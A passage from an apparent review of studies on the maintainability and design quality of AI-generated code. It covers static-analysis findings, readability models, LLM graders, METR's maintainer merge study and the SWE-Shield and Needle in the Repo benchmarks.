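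However, almost all of the difference comes from one task in xarray, a Python library for scientific data, which accounts for 386 of GPT-4o's findings, 392 of DeepSeek's and 386 of Claude's. Without it, GPT-4o has 39 findings and the other two models have about 30 each, which is level with the human patches. Oddly, three different models introduced nearly the same number of circular imports in the same place, with patches that usually add only a few lines. When the researchers asked for new versions of the patch, the count fell to between 181 and 183 every time, even when the prompt asked only for faster code. This looks more like a quirk in how the tool analysed that repository than evidence of how the models write code.

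The difference in patch size is more believable. The human patches added an average of 2.65 lines, DeepSeek's 2.35, Claude's 5.94 and GPT-4o's 16.71. GPT-4o added about six times as many lines as the human developers to fix the same 17 problems, and someone may later have to read all of the extra code.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether feedback helps by giving each model its own working patch and the list of CodeQL findings, and asking for a more maintainable version. Only nine of GPT-4o's 17 new patches still resolved the issue, and five of those had fewer findings. Claude kept 16 patches working, but only one had fewer findings and two had more, including one that went from 3 to 44.

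### AI commits in public repositories

Benchmark programs are not maintained after they are written, so researchers have also looked for generated code in real projects. The main difficulty is finding it, because developers rarely label it. Each study identifies generated code by some visible trace of AI use, so its results apply only to code that leaves that trace.

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, searched for commits whose author details or messages name an AI tool. They found 302,579 by GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin, in 6,299 repositories with at least 100 stars. Their search for repositories covered activity from January 2024 to March 2026, and most of the commits date from after mid-2025. They ran Pylint, the JavaScript checker ESLint and the security scanner Semgrep on the files before and after each commit, and counted a finding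 as introduced by the commit only if it was new and on a line it changed.

The commits introduced 484,366 findings, and 89.3% of these were code smells. Handlers that catch every possible error were the most common, followed by unused variables. In ArchiveBox, a tool for saving web pages, Claude Code added a block that ignores any failure to load a file, so a developer investigating missing data would find no error message. The maintainer fixed the block within hours.

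The static analysis tools detected no newly introduced problems in 90.9% of the commits. The other 27,677 commits introduced an average of about 17 each. AI commits also removed slightly more smells than they added, 439,817 against 432,748. This comparison favours the AI tools, because a smell counts as fixed whenever it disappears, even if the commit simply deleted the code around it. For security problems, the commits introduced about 1.5 for each one they fixed.

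By the time of the study, 22.7% of the introduced findings were still in the code. The share was 21.3% for findings less than three months old and 22.8% for those over nine months old. If older and newer findings are otherwise similar, developers remove most of them within a few months and leave the rest. Liu and colleagues checked a sample by hand and judged about 14% of the findings in it to be false alarms.

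*Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) used SonarQube to examine 1,210 bug-fix pull requests that coding agents wrote and maintainers accepted in 206 Python repositories. It found new issues in 13.2% of OpenAI Codex's pull requests and in 20% to 26% of those by Copilot, Cursor and Devin. Claude Code had the highest share, 53.3%, but from only 15 pull requests. Most of the issues were code smells, led by repeated pieces of text, functions with high cognitive complexity and unused parameters.

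The differences between agents mostly disappeared when the researchers counted issues per changed line. Cursor still had a higher rate, but it had only 40 pull requests, and one of them contained 233 of its 331 issues. Neither this study nor Liu's includes a human comparison, so they can show what kinds of smells AI tools leave but not whether developers working alone would have left fewer.

### Comparisons with human code

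Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, compared AI code with human code. They searched GitHub up to the end of 2025 for comments that credit an AI tool, such as "generated by ChatGPT", and identified the function or file each comment referred to. For each one, they looked for one or two pieces of human code of similar length, in the same language and repository, that predated the project's first known AI commit. This gave them 36,855 functions and other small units of AI code, and 7,471 whole files.

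Across 77 measures, including complexity, nesting and Halstead volume, the differences were small or absent. Many were statistically significant, but only because the sample was so large. The clearer differences mostly favoured the AI code:

- Duplicated lines made up 14.29% of the AI files and 27.57% of the human ones, mainly because human code had more in common with other files.
- CodeQL raised 10.04 alerts per thousand lines of AI code and 13.56 per thousand lines of human code.
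- The AI files had a higher ratio of comments.

Mao and colleagues note that earlier laboratory studies found larger differences between human and AI code. They suggest the differences are smaller in repositories because developers edit AI code to fit the project before committing it.

Because the researchers matched samples by length, the study can't show whether the AI code is longer than necessary, which is a likely weakness of AI code and was the main difference in Sun's patches. The human code is also older by design, so others have had more time to copy it. Most of the sample comes from ChatGPT, so the results apply more to developers pasting in functions than to agents editing whole repositories.

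The same study found that AI code needed more work than human code in the months after a commit. Static measures taken on the day of the commit, including complexity scores, did not reveal this. In the first week, the two needed similar amounts of further work. Over 30 and 90 days, the AI code had more edits by more people, was slightly more likely to need a fix and took longer to settle. The extra work was concentrated in a minority of cases.

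Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed agents' code for longer. They selected 182 repositories with sustained agent activity and tracked each line added between May 2025 and May 2026 until a later commit changed or removed it. They then classified each later commit by purpose, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature.

Overall, developers and agents changed agent-written lines about as often as human-written ones. The estimated rate was 11% higher for agent code, with an uncertainty range from 15% lower to 45% higher. But agent-written lines had a 49% higher rate of corrective changes, which were mostly bug fixes. The uncertainty range for that estimate is 5% to 112% higher, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones.

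More bug fixes mean that the code was wrong more often, which is a different fault from being hard to change. Developers might refactor agent code more if it were badly organised, but refactoring commits changed agent lines about 25% less often than human lines. That difference could be chance, or developers may leave agent code alone because they don't understand it well enough to reorganise it. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

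The human baseline in this study may include generated code, because developers can paste it in without crediting the tool. Xia and Miller point out that this would make the two groups look more alike than they are. They also found that agent code needed more later changes relative to human code in projects that merged more pull requests without review. Each extra ten percentage points of unreviewed merges was associated with an increase of roughly 6%.

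One study of whole projects is less favourable to AI. Xia and Miller cite He and others, who studied 807 repositories that adopted Cursor. Development sped up at first, but code complexity and static analysis warnings rose and stayed high, which eventually slowed the projects down. Small differences per function can still mean a large effect per project, because a tool that writes code of ordinary quality much faster leaves a team with far more code to maintain.

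### What developers report

Static tools can only find what their rules describe. Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, instead collected problems that developers blame on AI. They searched GitHub commits from January 2022 to October 2025 for messages such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot", and 230 of the 914 matches were genuine. They read 299 shared ChatGPT conversations in which the model apologised for something, and found 453 exchanges about a real mistake in its code. They also interviewed 17 practitioners and three researchers who use AI coding tools.

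The problems fall into 87 types. Functional correctness accounts for 38.8% of the instances, while maintainability and readability account for 11.8%. Yet 19 of the 20 interviewees brought up maintainability or readability.

The commit figure is probably a little low, because the search required a word such as "bug" or "error", and a developer who quietly tidies up a generated function is unlikely to write such a message. The interview figure is probably a little high, because the interviewers asked about each of the main categories in turn, which would have prompted people to mention problems they might otherwise have left out. The commits and conversations also include many early tools, so some of the problems may be less common now.

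The list of maintainability problems is useful even if the percentages are not. Pylint or SonarQube could find some of the problems, such as unexplained numbers or long functions. Finding others, such as overengineered solutions and code that drifts from the original architecture, depends on knowing the project. Half of the interviewees complained about duplicated or unneeded code. In one conversation, a developer pointed out that ChatGPT had rewritten the `PromptDescriptorViewer` component in a second place when it should have reused the existing one. A duplication detector would miss the second version if the model had written it differently.

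In another conversation, a developer asked ChatGPT to clean up a function with too many parameters. The model shortened the parameter list but made the function too long. A tool that only counts smells would give both versions the same score.

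## Readability models and AI graders

Coding rules and complexity counts reflect what their designers think makes code hard to work with. Researchers have also tried to predict the opinions of people who read the code, either by fitting a small statistical model to their ratings or by asking a large language model for a rating.

### How a readability model is built

Buse and Weimer (2010), in *Learning a Metric for Code Readability*, built the first general model of this kind. They took 100 snippets from open-source Java projects. The snippets averaged 7.7 lines, and each had three simple statements in a row, along with any comments, blank lines or headers around them. 120 computer science students scored every snippet from 1 (less readable) to 5 (more readable). Buse and Weimer left "readable" undefined because they wanted the students' unguided opinions.

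Buse and Weimer then described each snippet with 25 features, such as its average line length, its average indentation and the largest number of names on any one line. The students' average scores fell into two clusters, so they labelled snippets below 3.14 "less readable" and the rest "more readable". They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to estimate the probability that a snippet belongs to the more readable group, and used that probability as the readability score. They trained on nine-tenths of the snippets and tested on the other tenth, rotating until they had tested them all. The best classifiers put 75% to 80% of the snippets in the right group.

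The model's scores had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.71 with the students' average scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. A typical student's scores had a correlation of only 0.55 with that average. One person's taste or carelessness has little effect on an average over 120 people, so the average is easier to predict than a single person's scores. The model's higher correlation therefore does not make it a better judge of code than a student.

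In Buse and Weimer's data, average line length and the number of names per line were among the strongest predictors of readability ratings. Loops, branches and the length of names predicted little, and blank lines mattered more than comments. A model like this can easily score code with bad names too high, because replacing every name in the `delivery_total` function with a single letter shortens its lines, and shorter lines went with higher ratings.

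Buse and Weimer also ran the model on 15 open-source Java programs. Functions it scored as less readable were more likely to change in the next release, and more likely to contain lines that developers had last edited to fix a bug. The bug-fix result is limited evidence that hard-to-read code leads to bugs, because the model scored the code after the fix, and a hurried fix may have made it hard to read.

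Later models used other features. Scalabrino, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2017), in *A Comprehensive Model for Code Readability*, pointed out that the earlier ones mostly ignored the words in the code. One of their new features is the overlap between a method's comment and its names:

consistency = words in both ÷ words in either

Suppose `delivery_total` had the comment "Adds up the delivery charges". If we ignore "up" and "the", the comment and the names share two words (delivery and charge) out of six, so the score is 0.33. With single-letter names, the score would be 0. Scalabrino's group had nine students rate 200 complete methods and found that a model combining all the old and new features was more accurate than any earlier model.

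### How the models hold up on newer code

In *Back to the Future*, Wang and Barr (2026) tested the older models on 1,100 human-rated samples from six collections, including Buse and Weimer's and Scalabrino's. They also tested their own new model, BTTF, and two large language models that they asked directly for a readability score.

BTTF is a weighted sum of 11 features. Some are traditional, such as the length of the longest line. Five come from a small language model and measure how surprising parts of the code are in context:

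surprise of a token = −log₂(probability the language model gave it)

Names that suit the surrounding code are easy to predict, so they have low surprise. Vague, misleading and scrambled names are progressively harder to predict.

Wang and Barr also took 100 Java and 100 Python classes from well-maintained projects and made them harder to read in 13 ways, one at a time. For example, they removed comments, shortened names or inserted unrelated code. They then counted how often each model's score dropped, as it should when code becomes harder to read.

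| Model | Average correlation with human ratings | Correlation on the JetBrains collection | Score dropped after damage to names (Java) | Score dropped after any damage (Java) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posnett (3 features) | 0.528 | 0.324 | 33.0% | 33.5% |
| Scalabrino | 0.494 | 0.342 | 23.7% | 61.4% |
| Dorn (mainly visual features) | 0.416 | −0.053 | 55.8% | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.513 | 0.530 | 98.6% | 94.5% |
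| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.537 | 0.604 | 99.0% | 95.5% |
| BTTF | 0.638 | 0.540 | 90.8% | 93.8% |

The JetBrains collection is the most relevant to generated code. It appears to come from *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (Sergeyuk, Lvova et al., 2024), in which 390 programmers assessed 120 AI-generated Java snippets. The older models do badly on this collection. GPT-6.1 Sol does best, followed by BTTF and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which score almost the same.

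The older models also missed most of the damage to names. The score from Scalabrino's model dropped for fewer than a quarter of the affected Java classes, probably because its other features outweighed its features for names. The language models' scores dropped almost every time. However, none of the 13 kinds of damage involved copying a block of code, merging functions or putting a rule in the wrong file, so the test doesn't show whether any of these models can detect poor design.

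The averages overstate BTTF's lead. One of the six collections has just 17 programs, which Wang and Barr used to develop BTTF, but it counts as much towards the average as a collection of 360. BTTF's correlation on it is 0.869. Without that collection, BTTF averages 0.59, Posnett's model 0.53 and GPT-6.1 Sol 0.49. Wang and Barr also used all six collections to choose BTTF's features, which probably raises its scores a little.

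The language models did worst on Buse and Weimer's short snippets, where GPT-6.1 Sol's correlation was 0.206 and Posnett's was 0.751. One snippet passes unexplained values to a function and ends with a 116-character line, and the students' average score put it in the bottom sixth. GPT-6.1 Sol listed the unexplained values, a one-letter name and the long line, but gave the code 18 out of 20.

Part of the error comes from the human ratings. In *Personalized Code Readability Assessment*, Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025) drew 384 pairs of snippets from Buse and Weimer's collection and 384 from Scalabrino's, with the same person rating both snippets in a pair. They looked for any reason that could explain the two ratings, including reasons they disagreed with. They found none for 32% of the Buse and Weimer pairs and 23% of the Scalabrino pairs.

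Vitale's group also calculated how well an ideal model could predict each person's ratings if it always chose the most common label for a snippet. Its average F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.39 on Buse and Weimer's collection and 0.53 on Scalabrino's. Readers disagree too much for one score per snippet to suit them all. To account for this, the group showed GPT-4o three of a developer's own ratings as examples, but it still predicted that developer's other ratings less well than Scalabrino's model did.

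### Readability and understanding

A readability rating records how easy code looks to a reader, not whether the reader understands what it does. *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2025) reuses data from an experiment in which 63 students and professional developers read Java methods, said whether they understood them and answered three questions about each. Readers claimed to understand the method in 304 of 440 cases. They answered all three questions correctly in only 77 of those 304 cases, and got at most one right in 89.

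The researchers who ran that experiment compared the results with 121 measures, none of which correlated significantly with how well people understood the code, according to *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020). Most of the earlier studies reviewed in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability* (2020) had similar results, although that paper's own pooled data make cognitive complexity a partial exception.

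Combining many measures helps only a little. De Silva and colleagues trained eight models on features of the code and also prompted two language models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen2.5-Coder. They compared each model with two simple baselines, always giving the most common answer and guessing at random. The models often failed to beat the better baseline, and the largest average improvement was 33.4%.

The models did better when they predicted which of two snippets was easier to understand, or whether the two were about the same. For the combined judgment of all the readers, they beat the trivial strategies in 96.8% of set-ups, by as much as 159.8%. These gains are hard to compare with the 33.4%, because they depend on how well the trivial strategy does. An improvement of 159.8% is possible only if the trivial strategy scores below 0.385 out of 1, and a score of 0.8 can improve by at most 25%. Predictions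 for individual developers were less reliable. Still, reviewers often have to compare two versions, and the 38 practitioners whom De Silva's group surveyed particularly liked this approach for refactoring and code review.

### How a language model grades code

An AI grader is usually a general-purpose language model. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* describes the usual prompt as a rubric followed by a request for either a number on a scale or a yes-or-no verdict. A prompt for grading the shop's delivery code might define modifiability, include the function and ask for a score from 1 to 5 with an explanation. Another method is to show the grader two solutions and ask which is better.

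A rubric can give an AI grader very little guidance. Vitale's group told GPT-4o to label a snippet "unreadable", "neutral" or "readable" without defining the labels. Vague instructions are a problem for human raters too. *Multilingual Code Evaluation with LLM as a Judge* (2026) argues that ambiguous guidelines make human ratings of generated code hard to reproduce, including ratings of modularity and understandability. It studies AI feedback guided by a rubric as a remedy.

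A clearer rubric should make graders more consistent, but it can't make up for a missing criterion. Graders told to score only names and comments could agree perfectly and still give full marks to code that repeats the same free-delivery rule in three places.

### Checking AI graders against people

Researchers usually compare a grader's scores with the median of several people's ratings. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can make a grader look better than people. Nine students had rated 124 methods from Scalabrino's collection. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.23 among the students and 0.28 between the language model Mistral Large and the students' median. The study used Mistral Large because *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ouédraogo,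 Li and colleagues, 2025) had found it the best of four commercial models at judging readability.

The comparison is unfair because the 0.23 measures how well individual students match each other, while the 0.28 measures how well the model matches a median, which smooths out individual quirks. He and colleagues therefore compared each student with the median of the other eight, which raised the human figure to 0.40.

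| Compared with the median rating | Alpha |
|---|---|
| One student (against the other eight) | 0.40 |
| Mistral Large | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.17 |
| SE-Jury | 0.46 |
| CodeVisionary | 0.52 |

The three newest models scored lowest. SE-Jury and CodeVisionary, which combine several verdicts from the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini, were statistically indistinguishable from the students. They could score above 0.40 because agreement between people is not a strict upper limit. A grader that is more consistent than a single student can get closer to the median than a student does.

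The ranking depends heavily on the statistic. Alpha penalises a grader that is always stricter or more lenient than the panel, even if it puts the methods in the right order. This may partly explain why GPT-5.5 looks so poor here, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol had a rank correlation of 0.489 on Scalabrino's full collection in Wang and Barr's tests. He et al. also measured how far each grader's scores were from the students' individual ratings, on a scale where 0 is a random scorer and 1 is a typical student. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88, Claude Opus 4.8 0.85 and Mistral Large 0.82. The uncertainty ranges overlapped widely because the students agreed with each other only a little more than random scores would.

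Scalabrino and colleagues had reported high agreement among the nine students, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.98. For nine raters, that implies an average correlation of about 0.85 between pairs, which is hard to reconcile with He's 0.23.

People agree more about some judgments other than readability. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python when people rated whether a code summary covered the code's content. On the same summaries, GPT-4-turbo fell clearly short of He's human baseline, at 0.58 against 0.84 for Java and 0.63 against 0.75 for Python. The graders therefore look weaker than people on judgments where people agree well, but readability ratings are too noisy to show whether they are also weaker at judging readability.

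### Biases in AI graders

*Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of AI graders in software engineering, notes that their verdicts vary with the model, task format and prompt design. Smaller and open models often accept incorrect code.

A common worry is that graders favour longer answers. In He's data, the three newest models were worse than a random scorer at judging how concise a Java summary was, though better than random for Python. Their sense of what is too long can therefore differ from people's, but we can't tell from these scores whether they are too lenient or too strict. For code, there is some evidence against a simple preference for length. When Wang and Barr padded classes with unreachable or unrelated code, the two language models gave lower scores in 92% to 100% of cases. That padding was plainly out of place, so a solution twice as long as necessary, with every line relevant,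 would be a harder test.

Graders may also favour code written by their own model, but neither experiment tested this. A team could check by having two models grade their own and each other's code, then comparing the verdicts with those of developers who don't know which model wrote what.

The standard of comparison can also be wrong. *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025) examines how language models' quality scores respond to changes in comments, names and structure, and treats Scalabrino's model as the ground truth. That model's score rarely dropped when Wang and Barr damaged the names, so where its score differs from a language model's, the language model's may well be right.

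### The Human-Centric Composite Score

Researchers can also use human judgments to test the claim that execution tests reveal little about quality. *Beyond Pass@k*, published on the website of the machine learning conference ICML, combines readability, adherence to a developer's style and ease of review into a Human-Centric Composite Score. Its benchmark has 1,800 realistic coding tasks with style profiles and review annotations from 120 developers. Across six model families, the composite score had a correlation of 0.92 with pass@1.

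This is evidence that test results carry information about quality. Choosing among those six families by pass@1 alone would probably have led to code that also did well on the composite score. Kadam's comparison of thirteen models showed a similar pattern, although *PreMaQ* found no such pattern among four.

Six points are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, however. Chance alone would produce one this strong only about 1% of the time, so some link is likely, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.43 to 0.99. The correlation also depends on how widely the models' pass@1 scores vary. If the same relationship held, with the same scatter, among models whose scores were only a third as spread out, the correlation would be about 0.62. Teams often choose between leading models with similar scores, so the lower figure may be closer to their situation. As with CodeBLEU, a correlation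 between model averages doesn't help choose between two programs that both pass.

*Beyond Pass@k* also reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest composite score of the untuned models but not the highest pass@1. When the researchers trained models on pairs of answers ranked by the composite score, that score rose by 16 points while pass@1 fell by only 0.010. So the quality of a model's code can improve a lot with almost no change in its test results.

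Developers reviewed code optimised for the composite score 28% faster, and their defect detection rate was 15 percentage points higher. These figures are more convincing than ratings because they measure people's work. However, ease of review is one of the three things the score rewards, and code that is quick to review may still be hard to change later.

### Tests and developers on the same programs

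In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, Szych and Schwerk (2026) applied tests, static analysis and developer review to the same programs. They gave GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4 a fixed series of 14 prompts for a Python program that builds a family tree of species from their DNA. Each model made three attempts. Only two of the nine programs ran as generated, so the researchers corrected simple errors by hand before running seven tests and SonarQube.

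They then posted one program from each model online and asked developers to review the programs. The developers agreed or disagreed with 14 statements on points such as whether the functions would be easy to modify and whether the code was overengineered. Finally, the developers said which program they would choose to work on.

| Reviewed program | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
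| Tests passed, out of 7 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Code smells | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| SonarQube's estimated time to fix them | 64 minutes | 27 minutes | 41 minutes |
| SonarQube maintainability rating | A | A | A |
| Developers who would choose it | 0 | 4 | 6 |

The most popular program passed the fewest tests and had the most code smells. Szych and Schwerk suggest that developers may prefer code that is less correct but better structured and easier to read. But only ten developers responded. If each had tossed a coin to choose between Claude's and DeepSeek's programs, the split would have been at least as uneven as six to four about three-quarters of the time.

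GPT-4.1's program got no votes, which is firmer evidence. If all three programs had been equally attractive, the chance of any one of them getting no votes would have been only about 5%. Reviewers complained about its poor comments, missing documentation, chaotic structure and fixed values that users should have been able to configure. Yet it passed twice as many tests as Claude's program and got the same A for maintainability.

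Even this result may partly depend on which attempts the developers saw. Szych and Schwerk said they chose the attempt that passed the most tests and used static quality to break ties, but their results don't fit that rule. They used Claude's first attempt, which passed two tests, although its third passed three. GPT-4.1's first two attempts each passed four tests, and they used the second, although it had twice as many code smells and more than twice the estimated fixing time. The developers might have preferred the first.

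## Review by maintainers and checks of design rules

The ten developers in Szych and Schwerk's study said which program they would choose to work on, but they did not have to work on it. A project's maintainers have to maintain the patches they accept, so their decisions are a more practical test. However, they reject patches for many reasons, and only some of those concern maintainability.

### METR's merge study

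In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared maintainers' decisions with the results of SWE-bench Verified, which accepts any patch that passes its tests. METR collected patches that five AI models, dating from mid-2024 to late 2025, had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. It paid four active maintainers to review 296 of the patches. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine learning library, one on Sphinx, which builds documentation, and one on pytest, a testing tool.

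The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood before each fix. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a main reason. METR did not tell them which patches came from AI. They could not run the projects' automated checks. METR asked them to overlook missing tests because nobody had told the agents to write any, and this worked in the agents' favour.

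Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR treated that rate as the realistic maximum and divided the agents' merge rates by 0.68.

Of the 296 AI patches, 265 had passed the tests. Maintainers accepted a little under 40% of those, compared with 68% of the human patches. METR's figures imply that the agents passed the tests on about 57% of their attempts, and that maintainers would have merged about 22% of all attempts, counting every patch that failed the tests as a rejection. Dividing 22% by 0.68 to adjust for noise gives about 32%, which is 24 percentage points below the test pass rate by METR's more exact figures. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points. METR concludes that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged, even after adjusting for noise.

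The "roughly half" estimate is imprecise because it depends on the 68% acceptance rate for human patches, which comes from only 47 patches. The true rate could plausibly be between 54% and 80%. At 54%, about 30% of passing AI patches would fall short, and at 80%, just over half would. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Maintainers might also recognise fixes that their project merged years ago, which would raise the 68% and make the agents look worse by comparison.

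To check whether it was fair to count failing patches as rejections, METR had maintainers review 31 of them, covering 27 issues. The maintainers would have accepted a patch for only one issue. This supports counting them as rejections, but the sample is small, and the overly strict tests that Aggarwal and Hu found suggest that maintainers might accept a few more failing patches.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to complete tasks on which the model succeeds half the time.

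| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon, by tests | Time horizon, by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

METR had to extrapolate the minutes because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, so the exact figures are uncertain. The large difference between the two columns is more reliable.

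It is much less clear whether the gap between test results and maintainers' merge rates is growing. Merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test results, but when METR kept only the models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, well within the margin of error. The gap also varied by project: it was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, so we can't tell whether pytest's gap is larger because its code is harder for agents or because its reviewer is stricter.

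### Why maintainers said no

Maintainers gave one of three reasons for most rejections: the patch didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. A few rejections have no recorded reason.

The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. Although Claude Opus 4 hardly improved on the merge rate, patches that would previously have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, functional errors still made up "a meaningful chunk" of the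 rejections.

Part of the 24-point gap comes from patches that were wrong, which better tests would catch. About one in five passing patches on the same benchmark failed SWE-ABS's stronger tests, so wrong patches could account for a good part of the gap. The rest comes from patches rejected for problems that no test of behaviour can detect.

Not every fault that blocks a merge makes code hard to maintain. METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier study of one model on 18 larger tasks, separated missing documentation and problems with formatting or type hints from code that was verbose, brittle or hard to read and maintain. Only the last group directly concerns how easily someone can change the code later. A formatting error can hold up a merge, but a tool can usually fix it in a second.

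In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter, deputy chief technical officer of the Java company Azul, attributes many of the code-quality rejections to the maintainers' opinions. The 68% ceiling partly corrects for this, because fussy reviewers also judge human patches harshly. It can't correct for a dislike of AI models' coding style, which reviewers might recognise without being told that a model wrote the patch.

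METR doesn't claim that agents are incapable of writing mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor would normally read the review, revise the patch and submit it again. METR also thinks better prompting could remove many of the quality problems.

The models are also old by now. The best evidence on newer ones comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin and so has an interest in the results. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which open-source maintainers turned their own merge standards into grading rules. A patch that breaks an essential rule scores zero, and any other patch earns points for each rule it meets. The October edition, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), has larger tasks and stricter rules. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Both models could still improve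 a lot, but these are scores on hard tasks rather than merge rates, so they don't show whether METR's gap has narrowed.

### SWE-Shield and rules from past reviews

Maintainer review is slow and expensive, and someone has to repeat it for every new model. One way to automate part of it is to list what a project's reviewers usually ask for and check new patches against that list. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) does this with a benchmark called SWE-Shield.

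Each item on the list is a design constraint, which states a design problem, one or more acceptable ways to handle it, and when each applies. For example, Django has a function that locks a file so that two programs don't write to it at once. The constraint for one task is that this function should catch only `BlockingIOError`, the error that means the file is already locked. An agent's patch caught every `OSError`, a broader category that also covers many unrelated faults, so a developer investigating one of those faults could get a misleading answer.

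Yu and colleagues extracted the constraints with language models, as follows.

1. They gathered review comments from each task's original pull request and from the 20 most similar ones in the same project. A model read the comments six at a time and listed the design suggestions in them.
2. For each suggestion, the method compared the first and final versions of the code that the reviewer had commented on. A model judged whether the change had followed the suggestion, and if so, noted when the advice would apply.
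3. The method grouped similar suggestions, and a model merged each group into one constraint or kept them apart. Rejected suggestions stayed in as evidence about alternatives.
4. Each constraint went to the tasks it might concern, either because it came from that task's own pull request or because its wording resembled a description of the original fix.

This produced 10,885 constraints. Matching them to tasks gave 2,458 matches. Two annotators checked every match and kept 1,787, covering 495 tasks in six projects.

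Three language models each classify a patch as satisfying a constraint, violating it, or not being subject to it. A constraint counts as satisfied or violated only if at least two models agree on that label, and otherwise it counts as not applicable. A patch meets the design standard only if at least one constraint applies and the patch satisfies all that apply.

The researchers split the tasks into an easier set from SWE-bench Verified and a harder one from SWE-bench Pro. The table shows five of the seven agents they tested.

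| Agent and model | Task set | Passed the tests | Satisfied every applicable constraint | Violated at least one | None applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Harder | 13.44% | 41.50% | 39.92% | 18.58% |
| SWE-agent, Kimi K2 | Harder | 18.18% | 40.71% | 43.08% | 16.21% |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Harder | 42.69% | 50.20% | 37.15% | 12.65% |
| Lingxi, Kimi K2 | Easier | 70.25% | 32.64% | 43.39% | 23.97% |
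| Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | Easier | 76.95% | 42.80% | 36.21% | 20.99% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best design result of the seven agents, at 50.20%. On the harder set, it passed the tests three times as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro but satisfied the design constraints only slightly more often. Passing the tests and satisfying the constraints were also only weakly linked within each agent's patches. About 53% of the Claude patches that passed the tests on the harder set satisfied all their constraints, compared with 48% of those that failed. Yu and colleagues tested for this link in each of the seven agents and found no statistically significant association.

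That is probably too pessimistic about the tests. Two human experts agreed with the language models' verdicts 80.8% of the time in a sample of 318 patches, so roughly one verdict in five is open to dispute. Errors in the verdicts make any real relationship between design and correctness harder to detect.

The all-or-nothing rule also makes the design scores understate how well a typical patch follows the constraints. Tasks in the harder set have about four constraints each. If all four applied and an agent had an independent 84% chance of satisfying each, about half of its patches would satisfy all four.

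The study has no human baseline like METR's, so an agent that violates constraints 37% of the time could be better or worse than a human contributor's first draft. Many of the constraints come from a reviewer's comments on the original developer's first attempt, which means the developer broke them too before correcting the code. Yu and colleagues also found that some of the accepted human patches don't fully comply.

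When agents received the relevant constraints and were asked to revise their code, Claude Sonnet 4.5's violation rate fell from 37.15% to 30.80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 39.92% to 35.27%. Most of the violations remained, and every model except GPT-5 passed fewer tests after revising. These results give only modest support to METR's suggestion that feedback would close much of the gap it found, though the suggestion may be right for newer models.

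A violation is not always a maintainability problem either. In another Django task, the obvious way to remove duplicate records is a single call to `distinct()`. Django's developers merged that fix but later reverted it because it did not work properly with PostgreSQL. The accepted solution came nearly ten years later. Gemini 3 Pro also used `distinct()` and passed all the tests, which missed this fault in behaviour.

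### Needle in the Repo

The other approach is to write small projects in which good and bad design are easy to tell apart. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) presents 21 such cases, all in C++. Each contains some starting code and an ordinary request for a change. A solution has to pass both hidden functional tests of its behaviour and a hidden structural check of its design.

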